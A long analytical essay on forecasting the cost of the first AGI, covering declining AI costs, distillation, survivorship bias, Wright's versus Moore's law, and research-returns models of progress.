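| Test | Total yearly fall | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The two totals differ by more than a factor of two. The estimates for algorithms are almost identical, but this is weak evidence that the true values are close, because the 90% intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 on the science questions and from 1.4 to 7.9 on the mathematics problems. The table covers only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. With every open model included, the cost of a given score on the science questions fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from cheaper hardware alone.

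Meanwhile, the cost of running the top-scoring model through these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even as tokens get cheaper. If the price of a token falls to a tenth, but setting a new record score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the new record costs ten times as much as the previous one did, even though matching any older score has become cheaper.

### Using these rates for the first AGI

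A forecaster might use one of these figures as the decline rate k. The table shows how long a thousandfold gap between the cost of AGI and a flat budget would take to close at each rate.

| What gets cheaper | Yearly fall | Gap closes in |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model as good as GPT-2, in dollars | 2.5-fold | 7.5 years |
| Reaching a fixed score, *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 3.0 to 4.3 years |
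| Reaching a fixed score, Roodman | 13-fold | 2.7 years |
| Training compute for a fixed score, MIRI's median | 16-fold | 2.5 years |
| Training compute for a fixed score, MIRI's weighted average | 57-fold | 1.7 years |
| Price per token for a fixed score, Epoch AI's fastest case | 900-fold | 1.0 year |

None of these is the rate for a first project. The second, third and last rows show running costs. The other three concern training, but they begin only after the first success, as do the measurements that start from AlexNet.

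To apply a catch-up rate to a first project, a forecaster has to extend the trend back to a time before anyone had succeeded. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. MIRI's median rate implies that the same score would have taken about 10^27 FLOP two years earlier, in 2023, and the weighted average rate implies more than 10^28. No developer tried either run, so the data can't show which figure is closer, or whether 2023 methods would have reached that score at all.

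Costs may also fall unusually fast just after a first success. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. One plausible explanation is that developers rush out a new capability in an expensive form and then make it more efficient. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet appear to be examples. If so, costs fall fastest right after the date the forecaster is trying to predict.

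### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a smaller or less capable model, the student, to produce similar answers. If the developer owns the teacher, the student can also learn from the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which contains more information than the finished text. The teacher's developer has already paid for the long process of finding out which answers work, so the student's developer doesn't have to repeat it.

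The strongest evidence from 2026 that companies distil their rivals' models on a large scale concerns MiniMax. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than its Chinese rivals DeepSeek or Moonshot had. Denain and Wu connect this with MiniMax's spending. A company that can copy should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its spending on R&D compute. That share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 9.6% at OpenAI.

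The connection is weak, though. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run computation went to Hailuo 02, a video generator that conversations with Claude would do little to help train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is an underestimate because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's share is also about 12%, although Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often introduces itself as Claude. GLM-5 could have learned this through distillation or from AI-written text on the web. Denain and Wu consider the evidence from the three companies inconclusive.

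Researchers also disagree about whether to include distilled models when measuring progress. In their main estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues left out the ones they could identify, because a student's training compute doesn't include its teacher's. MIRI's author calls this unprincipled for a study of catch-up, since followers will use whatever models already exist. That is a good reason to include distilled models when forecasting how quickly AGI will spread after someone builds it. Leaving them out is closer to right when forecasting the first AGI, but it is hard to do well because developers rarely disclose which models they distilled. Ho, Denain and colleagues got similar results in an appendix that included distilled models, which suggests that distillation explains only part of the decline, unless many of the models in their main estimate had also learned from stronger ones.

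A first AGI project could still distil from weaker models, including its own earlier ones, but it would have to surpass the best existing teacher model. Other companies may also deny it access to their models, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude.

### The rest of the bill

Denain and Wu attribute the cost of being first to the number of plausible research directions. A leading developer has to spend heavily to find out which ideas work at scale, while a follower may learn this from a publication, a rumour or studying the finished model.

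Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on computation in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on serving customers. The reports also listed $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, and so estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research in 2024.

| OpenAI's computation in 2024 | Estimated cost |
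|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion |
| Other research and development, including experiments and unreleased models | $4.5 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.8 billion |

These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter of 2024 are projections. The estimate for final runs is also rough. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive run, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, which gives a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

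Much of the $4.5 billion bought less computation per dollar than the money spent on final runs. Chips stand idle between experiments, jobs fail, and engineers stop to look for bugs, while a final run keeps its chips busy for months. A forecaster who counts FLOP will therefore underestimate the share of the money spent on experiments.

If OpenAI had divided its GPT-2 budget the same way in 2019, computation for the whole project would have cost about $450,000, roughly 6,000 times nanochat's $73. This is only an illustration, since the 2024 ratio may not apply to a small 2019 research project.

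The first project pays for staff and data as well as computation. A follower does too, but it can hire people who already know the method and use a stronger model to generate some of its data.

The hourly price of a rented chip already includes the building and the electricity, so adding facilities as a separate cost would count them twice. A company that builds its own data centre does pay for these separately, and Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Only part of the $38 billion belongs in the cost of AGI, because the company can use the data centre for other work after the project ends. But the company has to raise all of it before the project starts, so a project that can't rent enough chips may have to raise much more than it finally costs.

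### Counting only the winner

When one of several projects succeeds, people will probably quote what that project spent as the cost of AGI. That figure leaves out what the failed projects spent, and it makes the winner's approach look less risky than it was.

Suppose ten companies each try a different route to AGI. The true costs of the routes range from $10 billion to $1 trillion, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and nobody can tell beforehand which routes are cheap. A typical route costs $100 billion, but each company has only $20 billion. Each then has a 15% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

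1 − 0.85^10 = 80%

The winner's accounts would show a cost below $20 billion. Another company that read them and had $20 billion to spend on its own approach would still have only a 15% chance of success. The ten companies together may have spent close to $200 billion.

In the same example, AGI would probably arrive even though its typical cost is $100 billion and no company has more than $20 billion, because only the cheapest route has to fit the budget. A forecaster who compared those two figures could be too pessimistic and conclude that AGI was still out of reach. With twenty companies, the chance that it arrives rises to 96%. The formula for the crossing date misses this effect because it includes the largest budget but not the number of projects. Real companies tend to follow similar routes, which makes the effect smaller than in the example.

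Selection also distorts measured catch-up rates. MIRI's method keeps only the models that used the least compute at each threshold, so a model whose compute is greatly underestimated determines the trend. An early version of the analysis gave rates such as 200-fold a year because a couple of models had wrong figures. The method also has to start each trend line at the first model past the threshold, even if that model used much more compute than it needed. Both effects make the decline look steeper.

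### How much of the saving reaches the frontier

Leading developers also benefit from falling costs, which is the best reason not to dismiss the catch-up rates altogether. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) attributes falling training costs to cheaper computation and more efficient algorithms, and leading developers can use both. A new chip lowers the price of a FLOP for every buyer. A better way of training on web text works for the largest model as well as for copies of old ones.

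Research also becomes cheaper when results are cheaper to repeat. For the price of GPT-2's original training run, a company can now train almost 600 models of similar ability and try a different idea in each. Research costs fall less for ideas that save little computation in small models but a lot in large ones, because testing those ideas is still expensive.

Some of the measured savings don't reach the first project. When competition reduces the profit margin on older models, the project benefits only as a customer, and it can't distil from an AGI that doesn't exist yet. In *The Price of Progress*, competition accounts for 37% of the fall in cost on the mathematics problems, measured on a logarithmic scale, but only 9% on the science questions. Most of the decline on the science questions therefore came from hardware and algorithms that could also help the first project.

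Making existing AI systems cheaper can speed up the research that leads to AGI, but only to a point. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which still need people. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited computation can't raise research output by more than a factor of

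(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90%. Lower prices bring output closer to the limit, but only new capabilities raise it. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the same way, a million cheap copies of a model may not replace one that can do something new.

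The rising cost of running the best models also hinders the first project. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its results, requires developers to run the model repeatedly. *The Price of Progress* suggests that the rising cost of tests probably reflects a rising cost of this training, which would make each round of experiments slower and more expensive. Leading developers have responded by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computation in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

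A forecaster could allow for all this by counting only part of the catch-up rate. Take MIRI's 20-fold a year for training methods, add cheaper chips at 49% more computation per dollar, and let s be the share of the 20-fold gain, measured in powers of ten, that also helps a first project. Then

k = 0.40 + 3.0·s

With a flat budget, a thousandfold gap closes in 2 years if s is 1, about 6 years if s is 0.25, and 17 years if s is 0. We can't estimate s from catch-up data, because they include no projects that tried to reach the same capability before anyone else had.

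## Whether time or accumulated production lowers costs

A dollar buys about 49% more AI computation each year, but the passing of a year may have little to do with it. Chipmakers also make more chips every year, and they may learn from making them. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a particular aeroplane depends on how many the factory has already built. Wright's law extends this to other products:

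cost = a·X^(−b)

X is cumulative production, the number of units made so far. The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. Every doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). With b = 0.32, the cost falls by 20% per doubling, which is roughly what early studies of aircraft found.

Wright's law does not include time as a variable. If an aeroplane factory closes for ten years, the law predicts that the next aeroplane will cost the same as the last one, provided nobody forgets how to build it. The exponential cost curve, C0·e^(−kt), predicts that the cost will keep falling while the factory is closed. A forecaster who expects AI investment to slow down needs to know which prediction is more accurate.

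### Why steady growth makes the two laws look alike

Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that X = X0·e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = a·(X0·e^(gt))^(−b) = a·X0^(−b)·e^(−bgt)

Everything before the last factor is constant, so this is the exponential cost curve again, with C0 = a·X0^(−b) and k = bg. A chart of cost against time would show a perfect Moore's law even though only accumulated production lowers the cost. Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, pointed this out in 1979.

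For example, if the cost falls 20% per doubling of X and X grows 40% a year, then g is 0.336 and k is 0.108. The cost then falls about 10% a year, much like the price of solar modules. After ten years, X is 29 times as large and the cost is 34% of what it was.

Now suppose that yearly output stops growing at the outset and stays at 0.336·X0. After ten years X is only 4.4 times as large, and the cost is 62% of its starting value.

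| Years | Cost if X keeps growing 40% a year | Cost if yearly output stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 73% |
| 10 | 34% | 62% |
| 20 | 11% | 52% |
| 30 | 4% | 46% |

With flat output, the cost takes 83 years to fall to 34% of its starting level. Each year's production is a smaller fraction of everything made before it, so the yearly decline slows from 10% at the start to 2.5% after a decade. An exponential fitted to the earlier data would underestimate the cost by almost half after ten years, and by a factor of about 12 after thirty.

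### Two laws with nearly the same record

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws on the costs of 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. As in Farmer and Lafond's work, the test was how well each law forecast later costs from the data available at earlier dates. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind, and the difference between them at long range was borderline statistically significant. The choice of technology affected the size of the errors about ten times as much as the choice of law.

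The test also gave Wright's law an advantage by basing its forecasts on actual later production, which a real forecaster would have had to predict too.

Nagy and colleagues also tested a law in which cost depends on yearly output instead of total production to date, as it would if costs fell only because of economies of scale. Its short-range forecasts were worse, which suggests that past production matters beyond its connection with the industry's current size.

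Sahal's algebra explains why Moore's law and Wright's law performed almost equally well, because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with a different statistical model and again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. Some of its estimates show how closely b × g matches the decline measured directly from costs.

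| Technology | Fall in cost per doubling of X | b | g | b × g | Measured k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 0.849 | 0.582 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| DRAM memory chips | 38% | 0.680 | 0.634 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Solar modules | 23% | 0.380 | 0.318 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 0.071 | 0.357 | 0.025 | 0.038 |

Telling the laws apart requires years in which X grew unusually fast or slowly. Such years are rare because X is a running total, which smooths out booms and slumps. Lafond and colleagues show that the variance of X's growth is roughly the variance of output growth multiplied by tanh(g/2), where g is the average growth rate of output. For an industry growing 10% a year, that factor is about 0.05, so the standard deviation of X's growth is less than a quarter of that of output growth.

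Wright's law can also fit the data well when its explanation is implausible. For American milk, where the database uses a measure of performance in place of cost, progress averaged 2% a year while cumulative production grew only 0.7% a year. Fitting Wright's law gives a b of 2.6, which would mean that costs fall 83% with every doubling of cumulative production. At 0.7% a year, a doubling takes about a century. It is much more likely that dairy farming improved for other reasons.

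*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) provides some direct evidence of progress without growing effort. It compared time with measures of effort such as patents per year, and found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where patenting didn't grow exponentially. Patents are a poor proxy for production, though, and a field can also benefit from work that its own patents don't cover.

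### How far a time trend can be trusted

A forecaster might not care about the cause if the trend itself is reliable. Farmer and Lafond put this to a hard test with 6,391 forecasts, each using only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. For solar modules, K is about 0.15, so a ten-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if based on five yearly changes and 1.7 if based on 33. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this version predicts, because one year of unusually slow progress tends to be followed by another.

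Errors also tend to be larger for technologies that improve quickly. Based on Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology with k = 0.40, like AI chips, would have yearly shocks about twice as large as those for solar modules.

These are good results for such a simple method, but they come from favourable cases. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including nuclear power. Most of the others belonged to growing industries. The forecasts therefore show that exponential declines often continue while production grows, which both laws predict. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast. Wright's law would predict this if production growth had slowed, but few of the records are long enough to check.

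### How outside progress passes for learning

The economist William Nordhaus (2014) argues in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that ordinary data can't separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway, and that attempts to do so overstate learning. Part of the problem is that falling costs also increase cumulative production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

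His model is short enough to work through. Let outside progress lower the cost at rate h, on top of learning:

cost = C0·(X/X0)^(−b)·e^(−ht)

Demand grows at rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and a 1% price cut raises sales by ε%. Each year, then, the logarithm of the cost falls by h plus b times the growth of X, and X grows by d plus ε times that fall. Solving the two equations together and dividing the fall in cost by the growth of X gives the b that a researcher would measure by ignoring outside progress:

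apparent b = (h + b·d) / (h·ε + d)

If h = 0.05, d = 0.20, ε = 1 and the true b is 0.15, the apparent b is 0.08/0.25, or 0.32. The researcher would report the classic 20% fall per doubling when learning provides only 10%. If learning had no effect, the apparent b would still be 0.20, a fall of 13% per doubling. The formula overstates learning whenever there is some outside progress and b × ε is less than 1, which seems likely for most products.

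Estimating the effects of time and production together is unreliable when production grows smoothly and exponentially. The two are then so closely correlated that tiny irregularities in the data determine how much of the cost decline is attributed to each. Nagy and colleagues tried a combined law but dropped it from their comparison because, although it fitted past data well, its forecasts had large, erratic errors. In Nordhaus's data, adding a time trend sometimes changed the estimate of b by more than a factor of ten.

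### A test in wartime factories

Separating the effect of time from that of accumulated production requires a case where production sped up and slowed down for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. An official review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and orders then changed with battlefield needs.

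Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had fallen sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. This counts against economies of scale as the main explanation. However, time and cumulative production both kept increasing, so data from a single product can't show which of them mattered.

The researchers therefore pooled many products, whose production rose and fell at different times. For each of three datasets, they estimated how much of the monthly change in cost was associated with growth in X and how much was a steady trend that production didn't explain.

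| Data | Fall per doubling of X | Share from production | Share from time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 records for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 46% | 54% |

The version published two years later, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that production experience and outside progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions". With these shares, the cost in the earlier illustration would fall to between 43% and 51% of its starting value after ten years of flat output. It would fall to 34% if only time mattered and to 62% if only production did.

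The result for labour is the least useful for total cost, since factories also bought machines that replaced workers. Lafond and colleagues cite an earlier study of Liberty cargo ships that attributed most of the improvement in labour productivity to extra equipment. The contract-price result is also fragile. The researchers left out the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, where prices had risen. When they gave each remaining branch its own time trend, the estimated effect of production disappeared, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out the original estimate.

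Nobody knows exactly how much of each product the factories had made before the war, and different guesses can raise the share of the cost decline attributed to time to about 70%. The data also contain no product-level figures for research, which expanded rapidly during the war. Its effects could be attributed to either time or accumulated production.

The shares also depend on how fast production grows. In the contract data, X grew by about 3.5% a month. If the same estimates held in an industry where X grew only 10% a year, time would account for more than 80% of the decline. The roughly even split in wartime is therefore not enough reason to assume an even split for AI.

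### What to count when nobody has built an AGI

Wright studied factories that made the same aeroplane repeatedly. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, he considered better manufacturing of a fixed design and ignored improvements from new designs. A first AGI project has no such production run. If *X* is the number of AGIs built, it stays at zero until the project succeeds, and the law gives the first AGI the same cost, *a*, whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130. Taken literally, Wright's law can't model a fall in the cost of the first AGI, only in the cost of later copies.

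The cost can still fall before the first success. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) examined 13 technologies that improved substantially before anyone sold them. The gains came from deliberate research, which produced new materials, better processes and smaller features. Because Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, their study shows that such improvement is possible but not how common it is. To use Wright's law before the first success, a forecaster has to let X stand for some related activity.

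The number of AI models trained is closest to Wright's original idea, since engineers presumably learn something from each training run. But doublings soon become hard, because a company that has trained eight large models must train eight more for the next doubling and sixteen for the one after that. Counting models also gives nanochat's $73 run the same weight as one costing hundreds of millions of dollars. If developers switch to fewer, larger runs, this version predicts slower progress, even if they learn more from each run.

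Weighting the models by training compute fixes that problem, but cheaper chips let developers use more FLOP for the same money, so a fall in cost would then directly increase X. Nordhaus worries about this kind of two-way causation, which would make training experience look more effective at lowering costs than it is.

Chips are a more natural fit because factories make them in enormous numbers. In the 2017 study's data, cumulative production of transistors grew 79% a year and their cost fell 39% a year, halving every 17 months. If cumulative production had grown only 20% a year, the same b would have given a cost decline of 14% a year, or a halving every four and a half years. Phones, cars and games also use chips, so cumulative production could keep growing through a slump in AI investment. But experience in making chips lowers only the price of a FLOP, so the forecaster still needs a separate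 explanation for better algorithms.

Spending on AI is the broadest measure of accumulated production, since it covers chips, experiments and researchers. Using the whole industry's spending, rather than one company's, assumes that developers learn from one another.

The yearly gains that Genewein and colleagues report can show what b would have to be. Hardware and algorithms together make a fixed result 4.5 times cheaper each year, while investment in computing hardware grows 2.5-fold. If cumulative spending grows at the same pace and causes the whole decline, then

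b = ln(4.5) / ln(2.5) = 1.64

and every doubling of spending cuts the cost by 68%. If X is cumulative FLOP instead, it grows 3.75-fold a year, and the fall per doubling is 55%. Both are well above the 44% for transistors. AI developers may learn unusually fast, but a simpler explanation is that some of the progress would have happened without their spending.

Whether time or accumulated production lowers costs matters a great deal if spending stops growing. The table shows how long the cost would take to fall a thousandfold, starting from these recent trends.

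| What lowers the cost | Spending keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | Yearly spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| Time and cumulative spending, half each at first | 4.6 years | 7.0 years |
| Cumulative spending alone | 4.6 years | 72 years |

The entries in the middle column are all the same because each explanation fits the same past trend. If time contributes even modestly to the decline in costs, the extreme delay in the last row does not occur, so a forecaster who accepts something like the wartime result should expect the decline to slow but not stop.

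Flat spending also lowers g, the growth rate of the budget in the formula for the crossing date. If cumulative spending drives the decline in cost, a slump in investment therefore delays AGI both by limiting what a project can pay and by keeping the price high.

Cotra's biological anchors report allowed only for the first delay, because in her model, chips and algorithms keep improving at the same rates after spending growth slows in 2025. If cumulative spending had caused all of that progress, the yearly fall in cost would eventually slow from 42% to about 13%.

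A period of flat spending would help show which explanation is right, though it might take several years. After two years of flat spending, the cost would be 5% of its starting value if only time mattered and 18% if only cumulative spending did. Estimates of algorithmic progress are so uncertain that researchers might not be able to detect that difference. After five years, the costs would be 0.05% and 6%, which researchers should be able to tell apart even with rough measurements.

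## How research spending changes the rate of decline

Wright's law treats progress as a by-product of making things. But much of the fall in AI costs comes from full-time researchers, and companies can choose how many to hire. Growth economists have a standard equation for how such research raises efficiency. It gives a steady exponential decline in cost, a decline that keeps slowing, or one that speeds up, depending on how the amount of research changes.

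### The research equation

Let A be efficiency, defined so that a fixed result costs C0/A. Then

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

The growth rate of A is the decline rate k of the cost curve. R is the research input, counted in researchers or in dollars. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall speed. λ (lambda) describes how well research can be done in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is below 1, some researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a β of 0.8, once efficiency has risen tenfold, the same researchers make progress at 16% of their original speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this equation for technology as a whole.

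Suppose first that research grows at a steady rate n. Progress is steady if the growth of R^λ exactly cancels the shrinking of A^(−β), which requires λ·n = β·k, or

k = (λ/β)·n

If k were higher than this, the difficulty of finding ideas would grow faster than research input, and k would fall back. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r, and is the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. The rate of a perfect exponential decline may therefore be r times the growth rate of research spending.

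If research stays constant, the decline rate shrinks:

k(t) = k0 / (1 + β·k0·t)

With the threefold yearly gain in algorithms (k0 = 1.10) and a β of 0.8, the required computation is falling at a rate of 1.8-fold a year after one year of flat research spending. The rate is 1.2-fold after five years and 1.1-fold after ten.

The third possibility is that AI does the research. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of AI systems doubles the number of AI researchers that can run, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

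growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ exceeds β (equivalently, if r exceeds 1), each gain makes the next one come sooner. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, a 32-fold gain in efficiency doubles the speed of progress. Taken literally, the model then implies infinite efficiency after 4.6 years, so some other limit must slow progress before that. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows, though less than it would with constant research.

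### How much research Moore's law needed

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, counted the researchers behind several long-running trends. Doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found that research effort was rising and research productivity was falling in every area they studied.

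Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to say that ideas are getting "harder" to find. Chip density has doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, a 32-million-fold increase, and there was never much reason to expect a constant number of researchers to keep doubling it on schedule.

The two numbers together give an estimate of r. If density grew steadily while research grew 18-fold, then

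r = ln(2^25) / ln(18) = 17.3 / 2.9 = 6

Density doubled six times for each doubling of research, so returns were high even though ideas were getting harder to find. But with λ = 1 and the number of researchers held at its early level, the equation gives a rise in density of about 3,500-fold (12 doublings) instead of 32-million-fold (25 doublings). Anyone who extrapolated Moore's law as a function of time alone was implicitly relying on an 18-fold expansion of research.

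### Returns to research in software

Returns in software seem to be much lower than in chips, and the estimates are less precise. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimated r for five kinds of program. The best data came from computer chess, where the estimate was 0.825. The table gives 90% intervals for the others.

| Field | Returns to research, r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
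| Reinforcement learning (experience needed) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets the parameter for diminishing returns to 1.25 by default and allows for about a factor of ten of uncertainty in it.

More recent estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The second paper reports central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only two of the seven intervals in the two papers lie entirely above 1.

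Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's values to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which puts r above 1, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. With the same β but an r of 0.73, each doubling takes 21% longer than the one before.

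Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, list several reasons to distrust these estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured research by counting people who had published papers, which misses work in neighbouring fields and may include people who contributed little. Training runs also grew rapidly throughout the period, and some innovations save much more at large scales, so part of the apparent return to research may be a return to computation, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which would make r too low.

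### Davidson's model of spending and progress

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson replaced Cotra's fixed rates of improvement in chips and algorithms with equations in which research spending determines how fast the cost of AGI falls. He expects that spending to accelerate as AGI gets closer.

His *Takeoff speeds report* derives the returns by dividing growth rates. From 2006 to 2022, FLOP per dollar on GPUs grew 28% a year while cumulative spending on chip research grew 5.4%, so r is about 5.2, fairly close to the 6 implied by Bloom and colleagues' figures. For software, he divided the 52% yearly gain in image recognition by 20% growth in research and got roughly 2.5. He then halved it to 1.25 because, like Cotra, he expected progress towards AGI to be slower than progress on a benchmark. His simulations use values from 0.8 to 5.

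Davidson guesses that once governments and large companies recognise what AI is worth, spending on chip research will grow 17% a year instead of 4% or 5%. Multiplying that rate by 5.2 gives growth of 88% a year in FLOP per dollar, which is a doubling every nine months. (These are continuously compounded rates.) But progress depends on all the research done so far, and one year's budget is a small part of that. If cumulative research had been growing 5% a year, FLOP per dollar would still be growing only about 44% a year five years after the change, and 61% after ten.

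The model also predicted that chip progress would slow during the 2020s, before the surge in spending. With cumulative research growing 4% a year, FLOP per dollar would grow about 21% a year. The measured rate for AI chips from 2023 to 2025 was 49%, or 40% when continuously compounded. Davidson had warned that his figure for chip research covered the whole semiconductor industry and that research on AI chips alone was probably growing faster. Nvidia's research budget, for example, grew 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. This is a reasonable explanation for the gap, but it exposes a weakness of investment-driven models, which can fit almost any trend if the forecaster decides afterwards which research to count.

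In Davidson's model, AI adds to the research input. He conservatively guesses that AI able to do 20% of the cognitive work in the economy would also do 20% of the work in AI research, which would speed up that research by a factor of about 1.3. If AI did 40% of the research, the factor would be about 1.8. In his simulations, AI's contribution shortens the time between AI that could do 20% of all cognitive work and AI that could do all of it by a factor of about 2.5.

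### When spending growth slows

So far there has been no real test of whether progress depends on investment, because spending on computation is still growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used OpenAI's projections of its own spending on computation up to 2030. Under those projections, OpenAI's computing power would grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The slowdown may provide a test of how research spending affects the rate of decline.

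They forecast the effect on the time horizon, a measure developed at the AI testing organisation METR. It is the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute (training compute × algorithmic efficiency). The efficiency follows the research equation, but with the computation used for experiments as the only input. If training and experiments grow at the same rate g, effective compute grows at

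g + r·g = (1 + r)·g

Halving the growth of computation therefore halves the growth of effective compute. If algorithms improved with time rather than with computation, the same change would slow the growth of effective compute by only about a quarter, assuming an r of 0.95, which Whitfill and colleagues take from Ho and Whitfill's work on OpenAI.

Under OpenAI's projections, AI systems reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the simple time trend continues. The delay grows to seven years if the systems have to succeed 80% of the time. Both delays assume that chips keep getting cheaper at the old rate, and would be longer if chip progress also slowed. Adding human researchers as a second input changes little, since halving the growth of computation still slows progress by about 45%.

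To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted. But models in the same family use the same methods, so the comparison supports only the link between training compute and capability. It can't test the disputed link between compute for experiments and better methods.

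The forecast also assumes that time horizons have doubled every seven months. According to Chan and colleagues, the doubling time has been about three months since 2024. Faster progress before 2028 would let AI reach more milestones before any slowdown in spending.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, predicts a milder effect, in which limits on computation slow progress "somewhat" and companies partly make up for it by investing more in algorithms. This is plausible if researchers and computation can replace each other, but the forecast still depends on investment, since the extra progress comes from extra research.

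### Would chips stop getting cheaper too?

Sales of AI chips now fund a growing share of semiconductor research. If AI spending levelled off, chipmakers' research budgets might level off too, and a forecaster who assumed slower progress only in algorithms would then overestimate how fast the cost will fall.

Several things could soften the effect of lower research spending on computing prices. Sales of phones and other devices also fund research into denser chips. New manufacturing methods take years to reach the market, so the research boom of the 2020s could still be lowering prices in the 2030s. Nvidia could accept lower margins. People have predicted the end of falling computing prices many times, usually by pointing to a real obstacle that engineers then overcame.

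If research spending were frozen, growth in FLOP per dollar would slow but not stop, because the researchers would still be working. With an r of 5.2, the equation implies that growth would drop from 49% a year to about 33% after five years and 25% after ten. A freeze would slow progress in chips less than in algorithms, because returns to research are higher for chips and progress therefore depends less on a growing budget.

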